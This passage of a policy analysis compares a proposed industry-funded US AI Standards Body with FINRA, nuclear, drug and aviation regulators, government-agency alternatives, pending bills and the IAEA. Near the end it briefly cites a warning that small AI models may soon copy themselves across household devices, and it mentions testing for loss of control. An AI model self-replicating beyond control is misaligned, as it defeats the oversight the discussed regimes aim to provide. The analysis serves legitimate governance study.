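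The Alpine litigation is relevant to the Standards Body because a decision to keep a model off the American market would hurt a lab much as expulsion hurts a broker. A federal agency would therefore probably have to review such a decision before it took effect. The Cato Institute points out that such reviews slow self-regulators down, and speed is one of the main reasons for self-regulation. It suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency and decide in advance whether a lab could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

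The other lesson is that letting the president or an agency choose most of the Standards Body's board, an easy way to protect it from the labs, could make it part of the government. Under *Lebron*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision, a corporation counts as part of the government if Congress created it by a special law to pursue the government's aims and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If the Standards Body met that test, its officials would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires. To avoid this, the independent members would have to be chosen some other way.

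### Nuclear plants, medicines and aircraft

FINRA is one of several American regulators that rely on money or staff from the industries they oversee. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and fund it. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect and grade each plant. INPO shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

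People who study self-regulation often treat INPO as a success, and its members had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant. Most utilities also sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing safety information. Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not change much until 1987, when the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down.

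AI labs share the first of these reasons, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But they don't share the second, because they compete for the same customers and a weakness in one lab's model is a selling point for another's. INPO's secrecy would also be harder to defend in AI, because people outside the industry would have no way to tell whether the body was too lenient.

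The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes money from the drug industry but uses its own staff. Since 1992 it has charged companies fees for its reviews of new medicines, and these now cover more than half the cost of that work. A company owes the fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and it can't take the drug to a more lenient American regulator. The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster.

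The weak point has been the FDA's review deadlines, which it negotiates with the industry every five years, when Congress renews the fees. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis. If it is right, a strict 30-day limit on testing AI models could do similar harm, because testers who found a possible problem late would be under pressure to finish before they had fully investigated it.

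The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on employees paid by Boeing to check and approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf. It delegated much of the checking of the 737 Max to them, including work on a new flight-control system that its own officials did not fully understand. That system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work reported potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over who may do it.

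In these cases, depending on the industry's knowledge and goodwill caused more trouble than taking its money. Hassabis's plan avoids the worst feature of the Boeing arrangement, because the Standards Body would have its own testers. But the body would start by writing its tests in consultation with the labs. Thomas also proposes that labs lend staff to the committees that draft the rules, to keep the body's expertise up to date. That would be reasonable if those people had no part in judging their own employers' models.

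### If one lab stopped paying

FINRA spreads its costs over thousands of firms. The Standards Body might have only three to six funders, which would put it in a much weaker position.

Suppose the watchdog needs $300 million a year, with half paying for 150 experts at Thomas's figure of $1 million each and half covering computing, security and everything else. Suppose also that five labs divide the cost according to their revenue. Apart from the salary, these numbers are invented.

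| Lab | Annual fee | Share of the budget | Fee if the others replace Lab A's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 million | 40% | – |
| B | $75 million | 25% | $125 million |
| C | $60 million | 20% | $100 million |
| D | $30 million | 10% | $50 million |
| E | $15 million | 5% | $25 million |

If the fees are voluntary and Lab A withdraws, the budget falls to $180 million, enough for only 30 of the body's 150 experts if computing and other costs stay the same. The other labs could make up the difference by paying two thirds more, but they would be spending extra on a body that no longer tested their biggest competitor. If Lab B left too, only $105 million of the original budget would remain. Equal shares would help a little, but one departure would still remove a third of the budget with three payers, or a sixth with six.

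Lab A probably wouldn't need to leave to put pressure on the body. It could mention that it was reconsidering its contribution while the body was testing the lab's newest model, and the staff would understand that an unfavorable result might lose them the money.

Compulsory fees would take away most of this power. Lab A would have to pay to sell Frontier-class models in the United States, and refusing would cost it far more than $120 million. The body would lose Lab A's fee only if the lab left the market or fell behind the frontier. With a reserve as large as FINRA's target, a full year's spending, the body could cover that loss for two and a half years.

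FINRA is much safer still. If a firm that paid 5% of FINRA's regulatory fees closed, FINRA would lose about $54 million a year, a third of what it expects to add to its reserves in 2026.

The Standards Body would therefore be easiest to pressure in its voluntary stage, when it would also be hiring its first staff and writing its first tests. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who runs the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, told reporters he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary testing. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards, according to Kahn. The example suggests that the roadmap should cover fees as well as tests, and make the fees compulsory first.

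In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 23 July), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy offer a partial remedy for the voluntary stage. Labs would sign a single agreement promising both funding for several years and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. A lab could still refuse to renew, but it couldn't threaten to leave in the middle of a test without breaking a contract. The agreement would need to set the amount of funding in advance, or a lab could meet its promise with a token payment.

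Thomas would collect the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The use of foreign and open-weight models on American computers would then help fund the body too, and no single developer would pay as large a share. The law would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing. This is a better tax base than a handful of labs, but it wouldn't reduce every lab's influence over the budget. Google sells computing power as well as building Gemini, so it would probably still be one of the largest payers.

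If the body charged labs for each model it tested, a lab could pay less by releasing fewer models and using its best ones internally. Basing the fees on revenue or computing would avoid creating that incentive.

### Who could sit on the board

An independent majority is worth having, but its value depends heavily on how "independent" is defined. FINRA's current public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, and two former heads of the SEC division that supervises trading. They have useful experience and meet the rule against business ties with brokers, but several spent much of their careers in or close to the industry. Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities.

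Appointing Turing Award winners, as Hassabis suggests, would not ensure independence from the labs, because many of the best-known AI experts have worked for them. Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton, who both hold the award, each spent years at Google or DeepMind. Banning all former lab employees would exclude some of the people who understand the technology best. A better rule would exclude anyone who currently holds shares in a lab or takes its research money, and require former employees to wait a few years before joining.

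Thomas doubts that the board needs famous scientists. Its staff would write the rules and run the tests, while members would mostly approve rules and settle disputes. Thomas therefore prefers members with judgement, political skill and experience of challenging management, more like activist investors than eminent professors. They would still need to know enough about AI to tell when the staff or a lab was misleading them.

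Thomas's proposal for choosing board members is more useful than anything Hassabis has offered. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A nominating committee, also with an independent majority, would propose each candidate, who would then need majority support from each group of members. The supervising agency could veto candidates but not appoint them, so the body would not meet one of the conditions in *Lebron*. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

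Requiring two majorities would make it hard for either the labs or a president to fill the board with allies. It would also let the industry members block a strong critic. Such a candidate could get through only if the labs' interests diverged often enough. They may, since each lab would like strict rules on whatever its rivals do badly. Thomas proposes that member companies elect their representatives together, so that no company owns a seat.

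The first board couldn't be chosen this way because there would be no sitting members to vote. Thomas would have Congress name it or set up a selection committee that included civil society and the government. Whoever chose those first members would have lasting influence over later appointments.

Federal supervisors must also be able to tell whether the body's tests are any good. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering the SEC for the role. The SEC has long overseen self-regulators, but Thomas notes that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The SEC could make sure that the Standards Body followed its own procedures and still miss a test that was far too easy.

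### Keeping the labs' money away from the standards

Two of the critics Kahn quotes reject the whole idea. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that self-regulation "is not viable". INPO is a counterexample, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The independent analyst Carmi Levy called the plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of harm. He may be right about the labs' motives, but companies can support a rule for selfish reasons and still have to obey it. Kahn concludes that FINRA may not be the best model for AI but may be the closest thing to regulation that the Trump administration will accept.

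Nguyen and colleagues take industry funding more seriously as a design problem. Before joining think tanks, Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. They compare the plan with credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so every agency had a reason to be generous. The Standards Body would be less exposed to this pressure if its approval were the only one that counted, as the FDA's is for medicines.

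The article proposes dividing the work into three parts with separate funding. The labs could pay for shared testing equipment and software. Outside institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. The article suggests pairing RAND, which has long done classified research, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Only money from outside the industry would fund the work of deciding what counts as safe.

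This division addresses the most dangerous form of capture. A lab that can influence the pass mark gains much more than one that can influence the choice of computers, and it gains on every future model. Writing standards is also cheaper than testing, so it needs much less outside money. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say who would provide that money, and they are vague about who would fund the testers. If the labs paid the testers, the problem in the example above would return. A small federal grant could pay for the standards, but Congress could then cut it.

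The Cato Institute would divide the work by subject instead. Private bodies would test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency and for biological risks under the health department, with competing evaluators in each field. Less would depend on any one organisation's judgement, but competition could bring back the problem of the rating agencies if labs could choose their examiner. Cato recognises this danger and wants a minimum federal standard for all the bodies.

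Staff can also be captured, because a tester who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason not to make enemies there, whoever pays their salary now. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers, scholarships in return for service, and rules on conflicts of interest, so that people don't treat testing as a step towards a job at a lab. Thomas proposes a professional licence for the safety officers inside the companies, who could lose it if they signed off on a bad evaluation. Hassabis proposes paying enough to attract top people, which should also help keep them, but he hasn't proposed limits on where they could work afterwards.

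### Smaller rivals

A body run partly by the largest labs could also hurt companies that want to compete with them. Thomas warns that established companies have an interest in setting the threshold for frontier models to suit themselves, since it determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules. A low threshold would burden small developers with expensive tests, while a high one would leave them without a vote on rules they would have to follow once their models improved. Thomas would therefore give the supervising agency control of the threshold, with the industry body only advising.

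Hassabis would leave that decision to the Standards Body. His main protection for smaller companies is the exemption for models below the frontier. He also wants representatives of open-source AI on the board, whereas Thomas would exclude companies that deploy open-weight models from running the body.

The exemption protects small companies only while they stay behind the leading labs. Suppose testing each model costs a lab $10 million in staff time and delays. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion, and 10% for one that earns $100 million. The smaller lab would face the larger burden just as it became a serious competitor.

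FINRA's rules suggest some remedies that Hassabis doesn't mention. Fees that rise with revenue would keep a newcomer's share of the budget small. The Standards Body could reserve a seat for the smallest Frontier Labs, as FINRA does for small brokerages, and Congress could bar it from burdening competition needlessly, as the law already bars FINRA. None of this would reduce the cost of the tests, so the body would also have to pay for most of the testing out of its common budget.

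## Should a government agency hold the power instead?

In June 2026, a few weeks before Hassabis published his essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed giving the federal government the power to block dangerous models. The main AI bills in Congress now take the same approach. A government agency would not depend on the labs for money, and it could enforce its own decisions. Hassabis told The Economist that an ordinary government department would lack the speed and resources for the job.

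### Amodei's plan

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, drugs and aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if designed badly. He wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration to regulate the models. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground the aircraft later, as it did with the 737 Max in 2019. Amodei likewise wants the government to be able to block a model's release or reverse it.

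Anthropic previously asked only for transparency laws such as California's SB 53. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, has ended that uncertainty. He thinks AI may one day be less like an airliner and more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules than he proposes now.

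Under his plan, every model above a compute threshold would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for the government or for private organisations that it authorises and inspects. Officials would decide whether to block a model, and could block it only because of those four dangers.

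Anthropic (2026) gave the details in a framework released with the essay. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company with a dangerous model would be exempt, whereas Hassabis would include it if the model scored highly enough. But Anthropic's framework covers some of what Hassabis leaves out. Developers would have to report every six months on the risks from their models, including internal-only models that were substantially riskier than their public ones. Outside evaluators would have access to each company's most capable models and publish their own view of the risks.

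Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes Amodei's agency as having the power to block models "from Day 1". Anthropic's framework is more tentative, listing several ways to give an agency this power and suggesting that governments could start with a lighter version. In one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model. It could step in only if the required reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. In another, it would have to sue the company. The government would then depend on outside testers almost as much as it would under Hassabis's plan.

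A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker still. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms.

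Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that even above those thresholds, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The FAA, by contrast, can ground an aircraft without going to court first.

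An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. The court requirement was one of the framework's options, but the framework also recommended standards for evaluators, and the draft let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself from an unpredictable administration, which seems likely given what the Commerce Department had done to the company in June. Anthropic has since said it will revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

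### Is the government too slow and too poor?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is the best test of Hassabis's objection. Events in June and July suggest that the government can move quickly. Axios reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after its limited preview began, following negotiations and testing with the department. The department lifted its order against Anthropic's models after 18 days. Both took less than the 30 days that Hassabis would allow his proposed watchdog.

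These models came from only two companies, though, and had a cabinet secretary's attention. A regular system would have to handle many more models, including updates and foreign ones. A private body without clear rules could also stall, as the department did in June.

His point about resources is stronger. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. Thomas says a very good AI engineer earns $1 million a year, so that budget would pay for at most ten of them for a year, with nothing left for computers. Most civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000. CAISI can borrow staff and classified expertise from other agencies and the National Labs, but those organizations have other work to do.

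Congress could fix much of this. It already lets the SEC pay more than most agencies, and it lets both the SEC and the FDA collect fees. It could give an AI agency both powers, although even the SEC's top salaries are far below $1 million. Hassabis's objection is therefore a good reason not to give the job to CAISI as it is, but a weaker argument against a new agency with its own income and pay scale.

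More money would not make the science of measuring AI risks ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan OpenAI published in June was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. Amodei and Hassabis also leave much of this work undone.

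David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump chose as his AI adviser, objects to any regulatory agency for AI. He called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and predicted that it would lead to long queues of untested models and an advantage for China (Fortune (2026)). Queues are a real danger, but they depend on the number of testers and whether the testers have a deadline. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan could create them too.

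### Who would answer for the decision?

An agency would have legal authority from the start. Voters would also have some control over it, because they elect the president who appoints its head and the Congress that funds it. Agencies must usually publish draft rules for comment, and people can request their records under the Freedom of Information Act. That act does not cover FINRA, and it probably would not cover a private Standards Body either.

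Many advocacy groups think government control matters more than speed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and others signed a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies," to set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. They also wanted models examined before companies used them internally.

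Control by elected politicians is also the main danger of an agency. A president could use it to punish one company or help another, and the June order shows how quickly officials can act without publishing a reason. Amodei worries about this too, and Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and give developers a fast way to challenge its decisions in court. These protections are sensible, but a company could still lose months of sales before it won.

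A private body would be harder for a president to control than a government agency, but easier for the labs to influence. The industry would still have some influence over an agency, as the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees showed.

One body should probably test what models can do, and another should decide whether they are too dangerous to sell. Testing takes scarce skills, and an outside body that pays well could do it better than a government department with low salaries. Deciding that a product is too dangerous to sell is a political judgement, so an official who answers to elected politicians should make it and publish the reasons. Hassabis's plan allows for this, since he wants federal oversight.

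### The three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had produced three serious proposals for regulating frontier models by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over models | Status in early December |
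|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan's revision of a July bill; no Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff; no Republican backer |
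| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

The FRONTIER Act would leave the most room for Hassabis's Standards Body. His body could write the good tests that the verification organisations would need, or become one of those organisations itself. The bill would also give the federal government the power to block a model, a power missing from the voluntary stage of his proposal. But he proposes a single body, and under this bill it might have to compete with others.

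The MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory from the start, skipping the trial period in which Hassabis wants to find out whether the tests work. The government would also make the final decision. His proposed watchdog could still do some of the testing if it qualified as a verification organisation.

The SAFE AI Act would replace most of Hassabis's plan. Government staff would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release, which would close the largest gap in his proposal. The government would write the safety standards and could limit how fast a company's models improve. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. An industry-funded body could still develop new tests and advise the regulator, but it would have little power.

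The bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. Jacobs said in the announcement of the outline that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, stressed clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

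The bill would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it in March 2027, the main system would start in September 2028. That is more than a year and a half after Hassabis's target date for having his watchdog running, and a voluntary body could be useful in the meantime.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from the summer. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As late as September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block models and would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under the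 December proposals, a model could pass the federal tests while its developer still violated a stricter California law. Companies dislike that uncertainty, but stricter state laws would give the public some protection if the federal tests turned out to be too easy.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has already released a framework that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). But President Trump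 could veto any bill the Democrats pass.

### What a compulsory test would need in law

A private Standards Body could make rules only for companies that agreed to follow them. If Meta or a Chinese developer refused to join, the body could publish a warning but could not make it illegal to sell their models. Large customers and insurers might avoid models that had not passed its tests, which would put pressure on developers without closing the market to them.

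The body's members could not safely keep unapproved models off the market themselves either. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to cut off anyone who sold one, they could be breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to shut out a rival. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could sue over a similar arrangement. A gas industry association had refused its seal of approval to the company's burner, and gas suppliers then refused to provide gas for it.

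The president's existing powers are also too narrow. Export controls restrict what foreigners can receive, so they don't ordinarily stop an American company from selling a model to Americans. The Commerce Department can ban some technology from hostile countries, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It might be able to ban some Chinese models too. A general rule covering both American and foreign developers would need an act of Congress.

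Congress could base such a law on its power over trade between states and with other countries, as the July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* does. The law would have to forbid companies from deploying a covered model without clearance. It would also need to define deployment, since a developer can sell access from servers abroad or publish a model's parameters. The law, or rules that it authorised, would have to set penalties, deadlines and a right of appeal.

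The definition of a covered model would be particularly important. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Under Hassabis's plan, a private organisation funded mostly by some of the companies involved would set the threshold, and so decide which of their competitors the law applied to.

Courts have objected to that kind of arrangement. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the private authority Congress had created to regulate horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. To avoid the same problem, a law on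 AI should let a federal agency change the Standards Body's thresholds and tests and overrule its decisions on individual models.

Rules on open-weight models could face a separate free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a model's parameters, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read the way they read code. If it does, the government would find it harder to defend a rule requiring developers to get permission to publish parameters than a rule on selling access to a model.

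## How far does the plan resemble the IAEA, and could it reach beyond the United States?

Congress could make the Standards Body's tests compulsory in the United States, but it couldn't send American testers into a Chinese laboratory. The IAEA sends inspectors into other countries because their governments have agreed to admit them, and Hassabis's plan includes no such agreements. The plan would reach foreign developers only if they wanted to sell in the American market, so it would have some influence over companies but very little over governments or over models that anyone can download.

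### How the IAEA works

Under the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, only states can be members. Each has one vote in a General Conference that meets every year. A 35-seat Board of Governors oversees the agency's work. The outgoing board gives 13 seats to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22 members so that every region has a share. Members pay on a scale similar to the United Nations', so rich countries pay most. Staff may not take instructions from any government and must keep the industrial secrets they learn at work.

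By itself, the Statute gives inspectors little right of entry. It lets the agency apply safeguards when it has helped supply the material or when a state asks. Most of the agency's access comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Each of these countries makes its own safeguards agreement with the agency. The treaty exempts five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, which have volunteered some of their civilian sites for inspection.

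A state with a full agreement declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors check that the declaration is correct and that it is complete, with no material hidden elsewhere, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards.

IAEA inspectors rely mainly on bookkeeping. They count items such as fuel rods, take their own measurements and compare the results with the operator's records, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 90 kg. It should have 530 kg left. If inspectors find only 522 kg, 8 kg is missing, roughly what the IAEA assumes a country would need for one bomb. The gap may be a measuring error, but the operator has to explain it. Between visits, the agency uses seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material.

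IAEA inspectors mostly visit on a schedule or at short notice, and can go only to the points in a plant where they expect nuclear material to pass. If a state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection. It asked North Korea for one in 1993, and North Korea refused.

Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared work. They can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can collect dust or soil samples outside declared sites. In mid-2025, 47 states still had no Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

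When the Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, it calls on the state to correct the breach and must report the case to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw its assistance, but only the council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

### Iran's route to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at sites in Iran that the government had never declared. The agency spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 its Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations.

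The board found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to a weapon, but it did not conclude that Iran had diverted any. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), the agency's head also couldn't give an assurance that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful, which the board considered a matter for the Security Council. But the board put off its formal report to the council.

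Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran has not since let inspectors return to the bombed sites, including its three enrichment plants. By November, earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran were back in force, but Britain, France, Germany and the United States complained that Iran was still refusing access, according to the UK government.

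On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thinks the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China, which both voted against the report, are Iran's allies and can veto any action. The agency estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but nobody outside Iran can say what has happened to the rest.

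The IAEA's inspectors did well to build a case from traces of uranium. But almost 15 months passed between the board's finding and its report to the council, during which the agency lost track of material it had been measuring. VCDNP (2022), an arms-control research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history by 2022, so governments have had little practice at handling them.

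### The two bodies compared

| | IAEA | Standards Body |
|---|---|---|
| Members | States | No states; AI labs would take part, and the board would include independent experts |
| Money | Contributions from governments | Mostly from AI companies |
| Legal basis | A treaty, plus an agreement with each state | Voluntary at first; later American law |
| What it examines | Nuclear material and the sites that handle it | AI models, shortly before release |
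| Access | Scheduled and short-notice visits, with special inspections in some cases | The lab hands over its model |
| Sanction | Report to the UN Security Council; loss of the agency's assistance | None at first; later exclusion from the American market |

Like the IAEA, the Standards Body would use technical experts to check claims that the public can't check for itself. It would also depend on the US government to punish offenders, as the IAEA depends on the Security Council.

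The IAEA and the proposed Standards Body differ most in what they look for. IAEA inspectors check whether a state has more nuclear material than it declared. The Standards Body would test the models a lab submitted, but Hassabis doesn't give it the right to look for other models the lab uses internally.

National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether a nuclear power station is safe enough to open. The agency's safety standards apply to a country's own plants only if the country asks. In the second stage of Hassabis's plan, the Standards Body would decide whether companies could sell a product, which would make it more like the FDA than the IAEA.

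The proposed watchdog's sanction could be stronger than anything the IAEA has. Russia couldn't veto a decision to keep a model off the American market, and the decision would affect the company immediately. But exclusion would only hurt a company that wanted American customers.

### Altman's international forum

Sam Altman's plan was the closest to the IAEA of those that the heads of AI labs published that summer. He had told the AI Impact Summit earlier in the year that the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 1 July, two weeks before Hassabis published his essay, Altman set out his plan in the Financial Times for an international forum led by the United States.

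The US-led forum Sam Altman proposed would include government representatives and independent technical experts. It would set standards, publish impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and dangers, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman wrote that it could also protect the labs from commercial pressure to race unsafely, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He named the IAEA as one model, along with international rules on aviation safety and finance. Axios described the plan as "an IAEA for AI" that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

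Altman would offer access to American AI on terms similar to the bargain on which governments founded the IAEA. The agency helps its members use nuclear energy and checks that they don't use this help for military purposes. Hassabis hopes everyone will benefit from AI, but his plan offers foreign governments nothing specific in return for adopting its standards.

Altman's forum would probably have a narrower membership than the IAEA. After the G7 lunch in June where Altman first raised the idea, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described it as a space for "different democratic countries" to work together, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). A forum of democracies would have no right to inspect anything in China. Russia and China sit on the IAEA's board, which slows the agency down but makes its inspectors more acceptable in countries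 that distrust Washington.

Its members might also have little say over the rules. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, describes safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard and then a "US-led global framework". Other countries would join a system whose main features Americans had already settled. After the June order against Anthropic, President Macron worried that one government could switch off everyone's access to AI. A forum that withheld models from countries that broke its rules could make that easier.

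Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' proposal if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them. SiliconANGLE doubts that enforcement would be easy, because labs train models inside data centres that outsiders can't see into.

### Is AI enough like nuclear material?

People who want an IAEA for AI usually want it to monitor computing hardware. Inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium because both are hard to make and can be weighed. The most advanced AI chips are also scarce, and only a few companies can make them. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so a government would struggle to hide one from satellites.

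*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases its case on the IAEA's record, including its discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. It proposes a similar mix of checks for AI. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities, officials would track important components, and chips would report their own use in a way that is hard to falsify. Inspectors would audit data centres and use satellite images and energy data to look for hidden ones.

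That account makes the IAEA's record look better than it was. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before any inspector had visited it. The agency did catch North Korea in the early 1990s, but North Korea later left the NPT and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection gave other governments a valuable warning and time to negotiate, but it didn't stop North Korea's programme.

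The analogy is much weaker for finished models because their weights (trained parameters) can be copied. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, an inventory will show that it is missing. A thief can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so inspectors who watched only data centres would miss small models running elsewhere. In October Anthropic warned that such models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across connected household devices, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026).

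Peaceful uses of AI are also harder to separate from dangerous ones. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI chips can run a hospital's software one week and train a model that helps with biological weapons the next. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has also been falling quickly, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed much in decades.

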